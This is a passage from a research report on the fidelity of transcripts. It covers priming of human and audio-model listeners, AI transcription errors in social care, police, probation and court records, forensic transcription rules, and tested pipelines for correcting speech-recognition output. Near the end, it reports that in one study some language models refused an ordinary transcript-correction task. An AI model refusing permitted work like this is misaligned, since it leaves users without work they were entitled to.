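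Human priming seems different, because the listeners reported hearing the suggested words. They may also have become more willing to accept a phrase without hearing anything different, and the experiments don't fully separate these two effects. A model's answers are also incomplete evidence of how it processes sound. A wrong transcript might change the model's internal representation of the audio as well as the weight it gives that audio.

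The conditions also differed. Fraser's recordings were so unclear that listeners couldn't agree on the words, while Billa's models usually understood the speech without a transcript. A person would probably hear "three" in a clear recording even with "five" on the page, but Billa didn't test human listeners. The York checkers missed errors even in good audio, but they had to find the errors themselves, while the models only had to answer a question about one detail.

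Other tests confirm that text can strongly influence audio models. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), misleading descriptions lowered one model's accuracy on questions about recordings from 87.8% to 1.7%. However, the prompt presented those descriptions as derived from the audio, so the model had some reason to believe them. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) found that when the words and the voice conflicted, six models followed the words 78% of the time on average. Those conflicts involved emotion, sarcasm or the speaker's identity, so the result doesn't show how often the models would accept a wrong word.

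Confidence may be as poor a guide to accuracy in models as it is in people. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that when text contradicts the audio, models' accuracy can drop sharply while their confidence stays high. A pipeline that sends only low-confidence answers to a human checker could therefore miss cases where a wrong transcript misled the model.

Methods that help people may not help models in the same form. One of Billa's prompts told Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering, but the prompt already contained the wrong transcript, so the model never worked from the audio alone. The instruction raised the rate of following the wrong text from 19.0% to 33.0%. Having the model transcribe the recording in one session and compare the two transcripts in another would be closer to a person listening before seeing a transcript.

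Separate sessions are easier to arrange for a model than for a person. Someone who has read "I shot the prick" can't choose to forget it, but a developer can start a new session that contains only the recording. This removes the influence of the earlier transcript but not the model's prior from training. If "loss of hearing" is much more common than "loss of hair" in the training data, the model may still favour it when the recording is unclear.

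Fraser's finding about plausibility also needs to be tested directly on models. Billa's wrong details were mostly as plausible as the right ones, so the results don't show whether models reject a phrase that fits the audio badly. Researchers could give a model the same unclear recording with several wrong transcripts, some closer to the sounds and others more typical of the topic, and measure how often it accepted each one. Giving human listeners the same material would show how closely the models' responses match theirs.

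## Reports from police, courts and public services

Police officers often write the first transcript of a covert recording, and they usually know what the case is about before they listen. Two of the clearest examples of people writing what they expected to hear instead of what was said come from such transcripts, and neither involves software.

### Drug talk that police expected to hear

In one British case, police thought the people in a recording were discussing weights of drugs. Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech expert, made an independent transcript, which showed they were discussing how much weight they could lift in the gym. Harrington, who described the case to the House of Lords committee, adds that such errors are not uncommon. Some police transcripts include words where the recording is too poor to transcribe or contains no speech.

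In an Australian case from the late 1990s, defence lawyers asked Fraser to transcribe a very unclear recording, and the result had many gaps. They then produced an existing transcript in which several utterances contained the word "heroin". Fraser recalls in *Forensic Transcription* that the audio held no phonetic evidence for the word, and that testimony to that effect helped win a not guilty verdict. Fraser was uneasy about the outcome because the speakers might still have been discussing drugs in other words. An unfaithful transcript can therefore also damage a sound case.

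Fraser asked why courts would use police transcripts and was told that officers "are the ones who can hear what is said". Courts attribute this ability to repeated listening, but Fraser attributes it to knowing the case, which also primes officers to hear what they expect. Checks by lawyers and judges don't reliably catch the resulting errors, as the "pact" transcript showed.

The fault in both cases lay with people. An independent listener could demonstrate it because the recordings still existed.

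### Errors in social work records

Many social workers now record conversations with a tool that transcribes the speech and then uses a language model to draft the case note. The model selects what to keep, so it has more freedom than one that only corrects a transcript.

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice?*, a study of AI transcription tools in social care. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that wrote a commentary on the study, says it covered 17 local authorities across England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff of the Institute described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* In the most serious example, a summary included a claim that someone had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, although nobody had mentioned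 any in the conversation. The social worker noticed the claim and removed it before the record went onto the local authority's system.

Bruff didn't trace each error to a stage of the tool, but the type of error gives some indication.

| Error in the draft record | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation that nobody had discussed | The summariser, unless the recogniser misheard a phrase |
| A misspelt name | Probably the recogniser |
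| The wrong person's name | Either |
| The weather or someone's pets, crowding out parents' distressing arguments | The summariser |
| Dehumanising language about children | The summariser |

In the first case, the recogniser was at fault if the intermediate transcript mentioned suicide, and otherwise the summariser was. Anyone with the recording and that transcript could check this quickly.

Many interviewees valued the tools highly. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that a pilot of a tool called Magic Notes had saved staff up to nine hours of administration a week. He compared the tool to a dictaphone with a typist, though it also draws up a list of agreed actions, which a typist taking dictation would not do.

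Morgan's staff must edit every note. Their managers also check that records are personal to the child and don't look AI-generated. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can judge both from the text alone, so an invented detail that sounded personal would probably pass.

The Institute's interviewees varied widely in how carefully they checked documents. Some went through each one line by line and saved no time overall, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. No one thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Both accounts can be sincere, since people don't know about the errors they have missed. Bruff says it is hard to tell how often errors occur, because local authorities mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

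### When the recording no longer exists

Documents in family court cases frequently contain AI-generated text, some of it from social workers' transcription tools, according to a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

The legal charity JUSTICE has warned that judges may be unable to check AI-generated transcripts. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, explains that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the audio is poor or has long silences. This makes the text more likely to be plausible, but also more likely to be fabricated. Lefley calls the risk "a design choice", which would place the fault with the language model and the company that built it into the tool.

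Lefley also warns that some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, while care proceedings often last for months. Suppose a local authority cites suicidal ideation as part of its case for taking a child into care, and the parent denies having said it. If the audio has been deleted, the court must rely on the written record and the memories of those present. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) points out that a social worker giving evidence months later may struggle to recognise the AI version of the meeting, especially if they never reviewed it at the time. The judge can still decide whom to believe, but nobody can establish whether the tool invented the statement or, if it did, which part of the tool was responsible.

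A parent who did make the statement could also falsely deny it, knowing that no official recording exists.

The family may sometimes have the only surviving audio. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that parents' recordings of professionals are increasingly common in the family courts, partly because parents distrust social workers' notes.

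JUSTICE described a risk, and its main example is the suicidal-ideation summary from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews. Several publications have repeated that example, but it is one incident, and the social worker corrected the summary in time.

### Copilot's comments in an expert's report

A family court in Cornwall dealt with a different failure in September 2026. An independent social worker acting as an expert witness had submitted five assessments in a case about three children. The Transparency Project reports that some contained remarks apparently left over from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One began, "This version is about half the length, avoids advocacy".

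The expert had told the court that Copilot played only a limited part and that she had reviewed her reports. The leftover remarks suggest that a language model had done substantial editing and that at least some reports were submitted without a proper check, which was a human failure. The remarks show that a longer version had existed, but not what the shorter one left out or whether it changed the meaning.

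The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or help with grammar and spelling, and called improving language and presentation a low-risk use. That may be right for most edits, but the grammar edit that reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars shows that even such edits need checking against the original.

### Speech recognition in police forces

A team that includes Harrington sent freedom of information requests to all 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales. Several replied that they were exploring speech recognition for recordings such as emergency calls and body-worn camera video. Some evidence storage systems already offer a transcript at the click of a button. The replies are evidence that forces are interested in the software, but not that it has caused an error in a case.

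Tests on comparable recordings suggest the kinds of errors that could occur. In a noisy pub, commercial speech recognisers transcribed "onion bhaji" as "Nicki Minaj" and "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". At a band rehearsal, they transcribed musical instruments as speech and omitted or garbled most of what people said. The recognisers made these errors themselves, as no editor was involved.

Few people would believe the line about Nicki Minaj. "Drug coverage" is more worrying, because an officer on a drugs case might take it as a garbled version of something relevant, much as police misunderstood the talk about weights. An editor model that knew the subject of the investigation might make the same mistake and change the phrase into a clear reference to drugs. Nobody has reported such a case, but Harrington warns that one-click transcripts could prime the officers who read them.

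Bruff reports that some other forces have banned AI transcription in meetings between police, social workers and children because they doubt its accuracy.

### What the Ministry of Justice has measured

Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe, a government tool that transcribes and summarises their meetings. The first edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) records more than 150,000 summarised meetings up to 12 February 2026, and the August edition records more than 1.2 million up to 29 July. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer* gives a total of over 1.5 million by 14 September.

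The ministry assumes that the tool saves about ten minutes per meeting, or 200,000 hours over 1.2 million meetings. It calls this an illustrative estimate that does not account for differences in meeting length, how staff use the tool or the quality of the summaries. Neither edition includes an error rate.

The assumed saving also leaves little time for checking. An officer who replays all of a half-hour meeting to check the summary spends three times as long as the tool is supposed to save. Officers can instead check from memory or replay only the important passages, but either method could miss an invented statement or an omission.

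Other published results also concern time and satisfaction. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5 in its early pilots. According to Scottish Legal News (2026), the National Audit Office estimated in October that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, and staff reported better-quality records. Their opinion has some value because they were at the meetings and know what a useful record needs, but it doesn't show how often a summary departs from the recording.

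In a written answer to Parliament, *Criminal Proceedings* (Sackman, 2026), the courts minister said that tests in the immigration and asylum chamber had shown "strong accuracy", but gave no figure. The minister also promised that any wider use of AI transcripts in courts and tribunals would come with ways to identify, challenge and correct errors. The ministry has since introduced a transcription tool across the immigration and asylum chamber. In April 2026 it announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. That study could provide the missing measurements for court hearings, but it would not test summaries of probation meetings.

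### From incidents to error rates

A well-documented incident proves that an error happened and can show its consequences. To estimate how often such errors happen, researchers need the recordings and a sample that includes records nobody has complained about.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran thousands of short recordings through OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about someone. Whisper invented text more often when recordings contained longer stretches without speech. No second model edited the transcripts, so the errors came from Whisper itself. The researchers tested Whisper in 2023, so the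 1% figure is not a guide to current tools.

Later research has measured parts of the problem. The recogniser that Harrington and colleagues tested in 2026 still supplied words for most of the stretches that trained listeners couldn't make out. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. The model worked from written notes, so speech recognition could not have caused the difference. Such a summary can mislead without inventing anything, so the fault is hard to see in any one record. Neither study gives the rate of errors in the records that social workers or probation officers file.

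Incident reports can't fill the gap, because staff can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors that read as nonsense and 100 that read well. Staff notice 90 of the first kind but only 40 of the second, the same proportion as the York participants who corrected "Yeah I know". If they report and correct every error they notice, 69% of the reports concern nonsense, but 60 of the 70 errors left in the records (86%) read well. Someone who judged the tool by the reports would conclude that most of its errors were easy to spot.

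Interviewees are also more likely to remember and mention a serious error, such as a false record of suicidal ideation, than a missing "perhaps". A collection of anecdotes may therefore overstate the proportion of serious errors and miss most of the small changes in meaning.

Staff may also start to trust the record over their own memory. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a two-week trial in South Korea in which four social workers used an AI scribe on visits to older people. They corrected some of its errors when they copied the notes into their usual systems. But they also came to treat the recording and the AI-generated citations as a kind of authority, and compared their own observations against them. The trial was very small. If the same thing happens more widely, a worker who remembers a conversation differently from a fluent summary may decide that their memory is wrong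 and not report the discrepancy.

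## What forensic transcription standards require

Forensic transcribers have long dealt with words that are plausible but wrong, but no single binding standard governs their work. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice calls expert opinion on disputed words in a recording "questioned content analysis". In 2025, Harrington told the House of Lords that this work was outside the Code's compliance requirements. Experts could therefore produce transcripts for use as evidence without first proving that they were competent or that their methods worked.

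The Code requires experts in the fields it regulates to validate their methods, have their casework checked and guard against cognitive bias. Harrington urges transcription experts to follow the Code voluntarily. Transcription experts also have no prescribed qualification, and laboratories often train their own staff.

Most recordings probably never reach such an expert. There is no agreed definition of audio that needs one, so the decision depends on whether the police know these experts exist, how poor they think the recording is, and the cost.

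### Police interviews and the Lords inquiry

Police interviews are usually much clearer than covert recordings, but their transcripts have no national standard either. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, described the results at a hearing whose transcript appears in the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025). An officer had told a transcriber not to use question marks. She never used one again, and neither did anyone who later joined her group. Two other groups in the same force were horrified when they found out. Other transcribers put a question mark after everything an officer said, including statements.

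In another case, a police force had made its transcribers formally responsible for the accuracy of each record. The transcribers still sent their transcripts to the interviewing officers with a note asking them to check the text. The officers believed they couldn't change a document that someone else had certified, so possibly nobody checked the transcripts.

*For the Record*, a pilot study from a project led by Haworth, examined interview recordings and transcripts from one police force. It proposes new training and guidance to make transcripts consistent, accurate and neutral.

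The House of Lords Public Services Committee's inquiry covered both interviews and unclear audio, and Scottish Legal News reported that the committee expected to finish by the end of 2025. On 2 December 2025, the committee published a letter on police transcription to the minister Sarah Jones. Jones sent the government's response on 10 February 2026, and the committee published it two weeks later.

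Such a letter can make recommendations to the government but doesn't bind police forces or courts. Haworth also warned the committee that it is hard to find anyone with the power to change the system. She said neither the College of Policing nor the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners has any responsibility for transcripts. Prosecutors seem to request them, but habit determines how lawyers present them in court.

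### Guidance from interpreters and linguists

In the United States, the most detailed rules come from a professional body, the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT). Its *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting*, last revised in 2019, covers recordings in foreign languages. An expert transcribes the speech in the original language, then translates the transcript into English.

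The document is a position paper and not a court rule, although the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit hosts it on its website. NAJIT calls the field "relatively unregulated" and notes that there is no specific certification for the work. A judge decides whether a transcriber qualifies as an expert witness.

Fraser's *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts* (2022), a research review that applies to transcripts of all kinds, divides transcription into three stages: capturing a record of the speech, producing a transcript from it, and interpreting and using the transcript. A courtroom stenographer captures the speech in shorthand, but in most other settings the first record is now an audio recording. People at each stage can work only with what the previous stage captured, so errors easily pass from one stage to the next.

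Fraser argues that bad transcripts are often not the fault of the transcribers, who tend to get blamed for them. For instance, many users complain that transcripts made from audio are worse than those made by stenographers listening live, even though a recording can be paused and replayed. Fraser attributes this to managers assuming that the recording makes the job easy. They hire less qualified people and give each one short sections of unrelated recordings, so nobody learns enough about a case to understand what the speakers are discussing.

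### Nine rules and their reasons

Harrington surveyed transcription experts in several countries and found that they agreed on much of their method. All used good equipment, made multiple drafts and took steps to limit priming or bias. The following rules come from these experts' practice and from the recommendations of Harrington, Fraser and NAJIT.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Listen before learning about the case | Expectations change what people hear in unclear audio |
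| Release context in stages | Relevant facts can help, but misleading ones can't be forgotten |
| Make several drafts | Repeated listening can reveal words and correct early guesses |
| Use independent transcribers | Someone who hasn't seen a wording is freer to hear something else |
| Mark unintelligible speech | Readers can see where there is no reliable wording |
| Give time points | Anyone can find the passage in the recording and check it |
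| State the limits in a report | Readers know how far they can rely on the text |
| Keep the recording as the primary evidence | A transcript leaves things out and may be wrong |
| Settle disputes before a jury sees the transcript | Jurors can't easily disregard a wording they have read |

These rules were developed for difficult recordings, and following all of them is slow. Richard Rhodes, the expert who corrected the police transcript about weights, estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe, so ten minutes would take 10 to 17 hours. NAJIT's rule of thumb, an hour of work for each minute of recording, is at the lower end of that range.

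Police forces couldn't work this way for every interview. One force told researchers that its 14 full-time transcribers produced 80 to 90 transcripts a week. Harrington wants an independent check whenever a recording plays a significant part in the evidence, but doesn't think experts should transcribe everything.

### How much context to give a transcriber

In the procedure Harrington describes, an expert starts with only the recording. The expert usually completes several drafts before receiving any background on the case, and then receives only what seems relevant. If the laboratory keeps the early drafts, anyone can later see which words the expert added only after receiving that background.

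Suppose a transcriber's first drafts read "meet me at" followed by an unintelligible word. The transcriber then receives a list of nearby streets and pubs and recognises one of the names, which would have been hard without local knowledge. If the police had instead named the pub where they believed a drug deal took place, the transcriber might have heard that name whether or not the speaker said it.

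Under NAJIT's guidance, transcribers begin by listening to the whole recording, which gives them some context from the conversation itself. Only in the final phase, and with the client's permission, may they consult people who know the language or the case better. The finished text must still contain only what the transcribers can hear. But because of priming, a transcriber could follow this rule sincerely and still write down a suggested word that the speaker never said.

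Fraser argues that transcribers need some context, because listeners can't interpret speech without it. The same stretch of sound can be heard as "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", depending on what the listener thinks the conversation is about. Fraser therefore disagrees with people who think transcribers should never receive any context, and warns that withholding it can create other biases that are harder to manage. Fraser recommends giving transcribers reliable, relevant information and keeping potentially misleading information from them.

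Harrington's advice for police transcribers allows either approach. They should be independent of the case and should know nothing about it "initially or completely".

Deciding which information is reliable is the hard part. The officers who thought they heard talk of drug weights would probably have considered the drug investigation highly relevant. The speakers' native language or a list of place names is safer to release, because neither depends on a theory of what happened. Even a list of names can mislead if it contains only the names that interest the police.

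### Independent drafts or draft-and-check

Some of Harrington's experts thought one person should write a draft and another should check it. Others thought two or more people should write separate versions and then compare them. Nearly all involved at least two people where they could.

The second method has a clear advantage when a draft contains plausible errors. Suppose a recording has 100 difficult passages and each of two transcribers gets ten wrong. If one checks the other's draft and corrects 40% of the errors (the share of York participants who corrected "Yeah I know"), six remain. If they instead work separately and their errors fall at random, both will be wrong in only about one passage. In 18 others, only one will be wrong, so comparing the transcripts will show that those passages need more work.

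But people's errors aren't random, because listeners share many expectations. A quarter of Fraser's listeners wrote "bank account" at the same point in the murder recording before seeing any suggestion. At that rate, about one in 16 pairs of listeners would have agreed on those words, although nobody knows what the speaker said there. Independent drafts reduce priming by a transcript, but not the tendency of two people to make the same guess.

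Comparing the drafts also ends their independence, so the more confident transcriber may persuade the other to hear a doubtful phrase. The transcribers can avoid this by marking a passage as uncertain if listening again doesn't clearly settle the disagreement.

Harrington's advice on checking seems to favour independent drafts, although she doesn't draw that conclusion. She recommends that checkers have no information about the case and no access to suggested interpretations. Taken literally, this rules out draft-and-check, because the checker sees the first draft, which is itself a suggested interpretation. The arguments for draft-and-check are mainly practical: it takes less time, and the checker can concentrate on the passages that seem most doubtful.

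A transcriber working alone can gain some of the benefit of a second listener by taking breaks. NAJIT notes that initially unclear speech often becomes clearer later. It also recommends a final review at normal speed and standard sound settings, because the adjustments that help with difficult passages can distort the audio.

### What a transcript should show

Under NAJIT's rules, a transcriber must account for every sound and every long silence. The code U/I marks unintelligible speech, and PH marks a word spelled by its sound. In NAJIT's sample transcript, a man asks a friend to come to "Nolasvil", which the English column gives as "Nolasveel", and both spellings are labeled as phonetic. An editor who changed the name to "Nashville" might be right, but readers would no longer know that the transcriber had heard something different.

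NAJIT also says that transcribers should distinguish voices without identifying them, using labels such as MV1 for the first male voice, because recognising a person's voice is a separate skill. If the client insists on names, the cover page should disclose that the transcriber didn't supply them. Descriptions of video should avoid guessing at motives, so a transcriber should write "raises hand" rather than "raises hand to ask question".

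According to Harrington, expert transcripts consistently include time points, while police transcripts vary in how often they do. Time points matter most in a long recording, where a lawyer who doubts one phrase may have little time to find it. Haworth told the committee that in her years as a barrister she had only one chance to listen to an interview, and that the recording lasted 45 minutes when the trial was due to start in 30 minutes.

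Experts also write a report on the limits of the recording and the transcript. Harrington says these reports describe transcripts as interpretations that could change if new information emerges. NAJIT's sample certificate sounds more definite. The transcriber declares the document "a true and correct transcription", but later adds that it is accurate to the best of the transcriber's "knowledge and ability".

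The transcript of the Lords hearing carries a warning that neither the members nor the witnesses have had a chance to correct it. At the end, the chair thanks "Dr Howard", although the witness was Dr Haworth. The chair may have misspoken, in which case a verbatim transcript should keep the wrong name, or the transcriber may have misheard, in which case the name should be corrected. The text alone doesn't show which happened, but Parliament webcast the hearing, so listening to the recording could settle it.

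### Verbatim records and readable transcripts

NAJIT wants transcribers to keep hesitations, false starts, repetitions, mispronunciations and grammatical errors. Transcribers may not "add, omit, or edit content". The aim is to give the court a written equivalent of the recording and let others judge what matters.

Harrington puts more weight on the need for jurors to follow a transcript without difficulty. About one in six adults eligible for jury service in the UK has low literacy, and a page full of broken words and special symbols may be faithful but of little use to them. Harrington's experts had no common standard for how much of this detail to include.

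Fraser compares a transcript to a map, which is useful only if it suits the person using it. A simple sketch may help someone find a shop better than a detailed Ordnance Survey map would, and a map that included everything would be as unwieldy as the landscape. Fraser therefore doubts that the detailed transcripts linguists make for research, and usually interpret themselves, are always the right model for courts, where jurors have to interpret someone else's transcript.

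Choosing what to leave out still requires judgement about the evidence. A hesitation may be unimportant in most of an interview but significant just before a denial. Someone preparing a readable version has to decide whether it matters, often without knowing which issues will be central at the trial.

The problem is greatest when a transcript includes summaries. Police interview records often mix word-for-word passages with the transcriber's summary of the rest. James Tompkinson, a linguist who worked with Haworth, told the committee that when he asks students to summarise a recording, he gets as many different summaries as there are students. In police forces, typists, who have no legal training, write the summaries and must decide which parts of an interview are important.

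English law makes omissions by transcribers especially risky. If defendants rely in court on something they didn't mention when police questioned them, the court may hold that against them. Haworth pointed out that a defendant may have mentioned it but the transcriber left it out of the summary. NAJIT advises transcribers to warn clients who ask for a summary that deciding what is important is outside a transcriber's expertise.

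One way to ease the conflict is to keep both a verbatim record for checking and a reading copy for people who need to follow the conversation. NAJIT already does something similar with translations, using a standard format with three columns for the speaker, the original words and the English version, so that anyone who knows both languages can compare them line by line. A reading copy would need the same kind of link to the verbatim record, or readers might use it without consulting the record.

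More detail in the transcript can't make up for the loss of the speaker's voice. In an experiment with about 250 people, Haworth, Tompkinson and Felicity Deamer gave some participants the audio of an interview and others a transcript of it. The two groups differed significantly in whether they thought the interviewee was telling the truth. According to Tompkinson, later work suggests that the effect depends on the interviewee, so courts can't correct for it by assuming that transcripts always make people seem more or less honest.

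### Playing the recording in court

Haworth and Tompkinson want courts to use the recordings of police interviews by default. In England and Wales, prosecutors often have the transcript read aloud instead, with one person playing the interviewer and another the suspect. This adds a new performance to the evidence and gives the prosecution control over the tone of the defendant's answers.

Haworth believes the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows a transcript into evidence as a copy of the recording, but she argues that a transcript is not a copy. She would keep transcripts, because people need a text they can skim. Fraser thinks transcripts and recordings work best together. A reliable transcript can help people hear the words, as subtitles do, while the audio preserves the intonation.

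Playing a recording helps only if people can make out what is said. Rhodes has seen courts play poor recordings over loudspeakers in echoing rooms, where the speech was extremely hard to understand. Jurors may then depend on the transcript, even though the recording is officially the evidence. Harrington recommends good headphones, a quiet room and the chance to listen repeatedly, ideally with software that links the text to the audio.

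A wrong transcript can prime listeners even when they have good equipment. Juries often have to judge whether a transcript is accurate, but Harrington points out that they receive one because they can't make out the words without it. Jurors who depend on the transcript can't also check it independently.

Giving the jury two rival versions may not be fair either. Harrington warns that jurors may favour the version they see first, which will often be the prosecution's. Judges can be primed too, so she doesn't think they should settle the dispute alone. She suggests that independent parties, such as forensic speech experts, examine disputed wording before the trial, but doesn't set out a procedure.

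Such a procedure would have to cover cases where the experts disagree or can't make out the words. Marking the passage as unintelligible would follow the rule for unclear speech and avoid priming the jury, but one side might object that it had lost the chance to argue about important evidence. Both the objection and the risk of error become more serious the more a case depends on a few unclear words.

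### Interpretation and expertise

Fraser argues that every transcript is "a" transcript and never "the" transcript, because someone has to choose what to include and how to represent it. Two people rarely produce exactly the same text, even from clear speech. Linguistics teachers use this to catch cheating, since identical transcripts suggest that one student copied from another.

Some transcripts are still better than others. Either "gonna" or "going to" may be suitable, since that is a choice about how to represent speech, but whether a patient said "hair" or "hearing" is a question of fact, even if the recording is too poor to answer it. Fraser also distinguishes expert judgement from personal preference. The expert should have no stake in the outcome, have reliable information about the context, and be able to explain and justify each decision.

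Phonetic training is valuable because it lets an expert test a proposed phrase against the sounds. But Harrington says a transcriber also needs, among other things, familiarity with the accent, an understanding of priming and a realistic sense of what people can hear. Fraser adds that even a linguist's transcript may fail if the people who use it misunderstand it.

Phonetic evidence may also be better at ruling out a phrase than at finding the right one. The experts in the Bain case agreed that the police officer's wording was wrong, but the alternative some of them offered was tentative. Even trained phoneticians missed errors in CrisperWhisper's output and could not make out some of the speech. Transcription by experts therefore still requires independent drafts and gaps for unclear speech.

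The experts' agreement in Harrington's survey shows which methods they use, but not how accurate the results are. Nobody can measure accuracy for most disputed recordings, because nobody knows what the speaker said. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding noise to clear recordings, as Harrington did with the mock police interviews. They could then give the same audio to teams using independent drafts and teams using draft-and-check, and count the wrong words, missed words and marked gaps in each set of transcripts. Fraser told the committee that standards need this kind of testing before police forces adopt them, even for details as small as question marks.

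## Tests of pipeline designs that protect fidelity

Researchers have tested pipeline designs that resemble several of the forensic rules, usually to lower an error rate rather than to imitate forensic practice. Each of these designs can prevent an editor from making good changes as well as bad ones.

### Choosing among the recogniser's candidates

A text-only editor can't consult the recording, but a developer can limit the final transcript to wording the speech recogniser proposed. *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of doing this with GPT-3.5. In the first, the model picks one of the recogniser's five candidate transcripts. In the second, the model writes a correction freely, and a program then replaces that correction with whichever candidate needs the fewest changes to match it.

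The table shows word error rates (WER) for free correction and for the second method, with one worked example in the prompt. The first recogniser was trained only on audiobooks.

| Recogniser | Recordings | Unedited | Free correction | Closest candidate | Best candidate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook-trained | Audiobooks | 6.90% | 6.29% | 6.24% | 4.59% |
| Audiobook-trained | TED talks | 13.53% | 10.13% | 11.96% | 10.71% |
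| Audiobook-trained | Short read sentences | 23.67% | 19.35% | 21.13% | 17.95% |
| Whisper | Audiobooks | 7.37% | 7.18% | 7.03% | 5.24% |
| Whisper | TED talks | 3.89% | 4.96% | 4.58% | 2.59% |
| Whisper | Short read sentences | 9.03% | 8.45% | 8.53% | 5.59% |

The restriction helped in three rows and hurt in the other three. On Whisper's TED transcripts, which were already good, it removed about a third of the harm that free correction did. On the other recogniser's TED transcripts, it lost more than half of the improvement that free correction made. Free correction did better there than always picking the best of the five candidates would have, because GPT-3.5 supplied correct words that appeared in none of them.

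Having the editor choose from a list of candidates doesn't guarantee fidelity either. One TED speaker said "now that that blew my mind and you know". Whisper's first candidate dropped only the repeated "that". GPT-3.5 chose the fifth, which also dropped "you know" and added an "and" later in the sentence. Ma and colleagues found that the model tended to choose more coherent candidates, so it may pick a smoothed version if the list contains one.

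Restriction can also fail with a newer model than GPT-3.5. When Hao and colleagues had Qwen3 choose from five candidate Frisian transcripts, the WER was 14.7%, compared with at most 14.4% when it wrote freely, and both were higher than the WER without editing.

### Filling only the gaps

A candidate list usually agrees on most words, so a stricter design fixes those and lets the editor decide only the rest. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Listen Again and Choose the Right Answer*, called their version ClozeGER, after the cloze test used in language teaching. It works in four steps:

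1. A program aligns the five candidates. Words they share become fixed text, and each point of disagreement becomes a numbered blank with lettered options, one of which may be "no word".
2. A model that accepts audio receives the recording and the test, and picks a letter for each blank.
3. The program corrects for the model's habit of picking option A.
4. The model receives the completed sentence and the recording, and corrects the whole sentence freely.

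The third step was necessary because option A, which came from the recogniser's first candidate, was the right answer about three quarters of the time in training, and the model learned to favour it even more strongly than that. The program therefore divides the model's probability for each letter by its average probability for that letter across many questions with the options rotated. On business news, those averages were 95.7% for A and 2.9% for B. If the model gives A a probability of 90% and B 8% for a blank, dividing gives 0.94 for A and 2.76 for B, so the program chooses B. This correction raised the share of business news blanks filled correctly from 84.7% to 92.6%.

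The table gives the WER for five of the nine test sets. All the edited versions come from models that also had the audio.

| Recordings | Unedited | Free correction | Blanks only | Blanks, option bias removed | With the final free pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business news | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| TED talks | 6.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Air-travel queries | 7.3% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
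| Speech in noisy places | 9.4% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Accented English | 14.4% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 8.5% |

Filling blanks alone did worse than free correction on all nine sets, and on five of them even after the program removed the option bias. Filling blanks can't repair an error that all five candidates share, as when the speaker said "needs" and every candidate had "need". The best results came from the fourth step, which lifts the restriction, so they don't show that a strictly limited editor is better.

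These results also give little evidence about the value of the audio. A text-only version built on a different model had a lower final WER than the audio version on five sets, a higher one on three and the same on one. The audio model dates from 2023 and converted speech into only 1,000 kinds of sound unit, so it may have lost detail it needed.

### Editing only doubtful sentences

NAJIT tells transcribers not to add, omit or edit content. Applied literally, this rule would prevent an AI editor from making any corrections, so developers instead try to stop it from changing text that is probably right.

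Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, did this entirely with prompts. A language model first checks whether a transcribed sentence contains an error and leaves the sentence unchanged if it finds none. If it finds one, it locates the doubtful word, writes out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding alternatives and picks one. If it isn't more confident in the new sentence than in the old one, it tries again, up to a set limit. Finally, it checks that its answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If either check fails, the program restores the original sentence.

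The researchers added these parts one at a time for DeepSeek-V2, editing Mandarin transcripts. The figures are errors per 100 characters.

| Parts in use | All errors | Inserted characters |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 5.06 | 0.12 |
| A plain request to correct the text | 53.10 | 38.76 |
| Error detection first | 8.19 | 2.10 |
| Step-by-step correction | 7.05 | 0.68 |
| Repeated attempts | 4.89 | 0.27 |
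| Final check | 4.69 | 0.20 |

Most of the fall from 53.10 came from preventing serious malfunctions. With plain prompts, the models Fang and colleagues tested sometimes refused the task, repeated a word over and over, or continued the story instead of correcting it. Newer models are less likely to do this, so the smaller improvement over no editing, from 5.06 to 4.69, is the more useful result. The pipeline used about 3.4 times as many tokens as the plain prompt.

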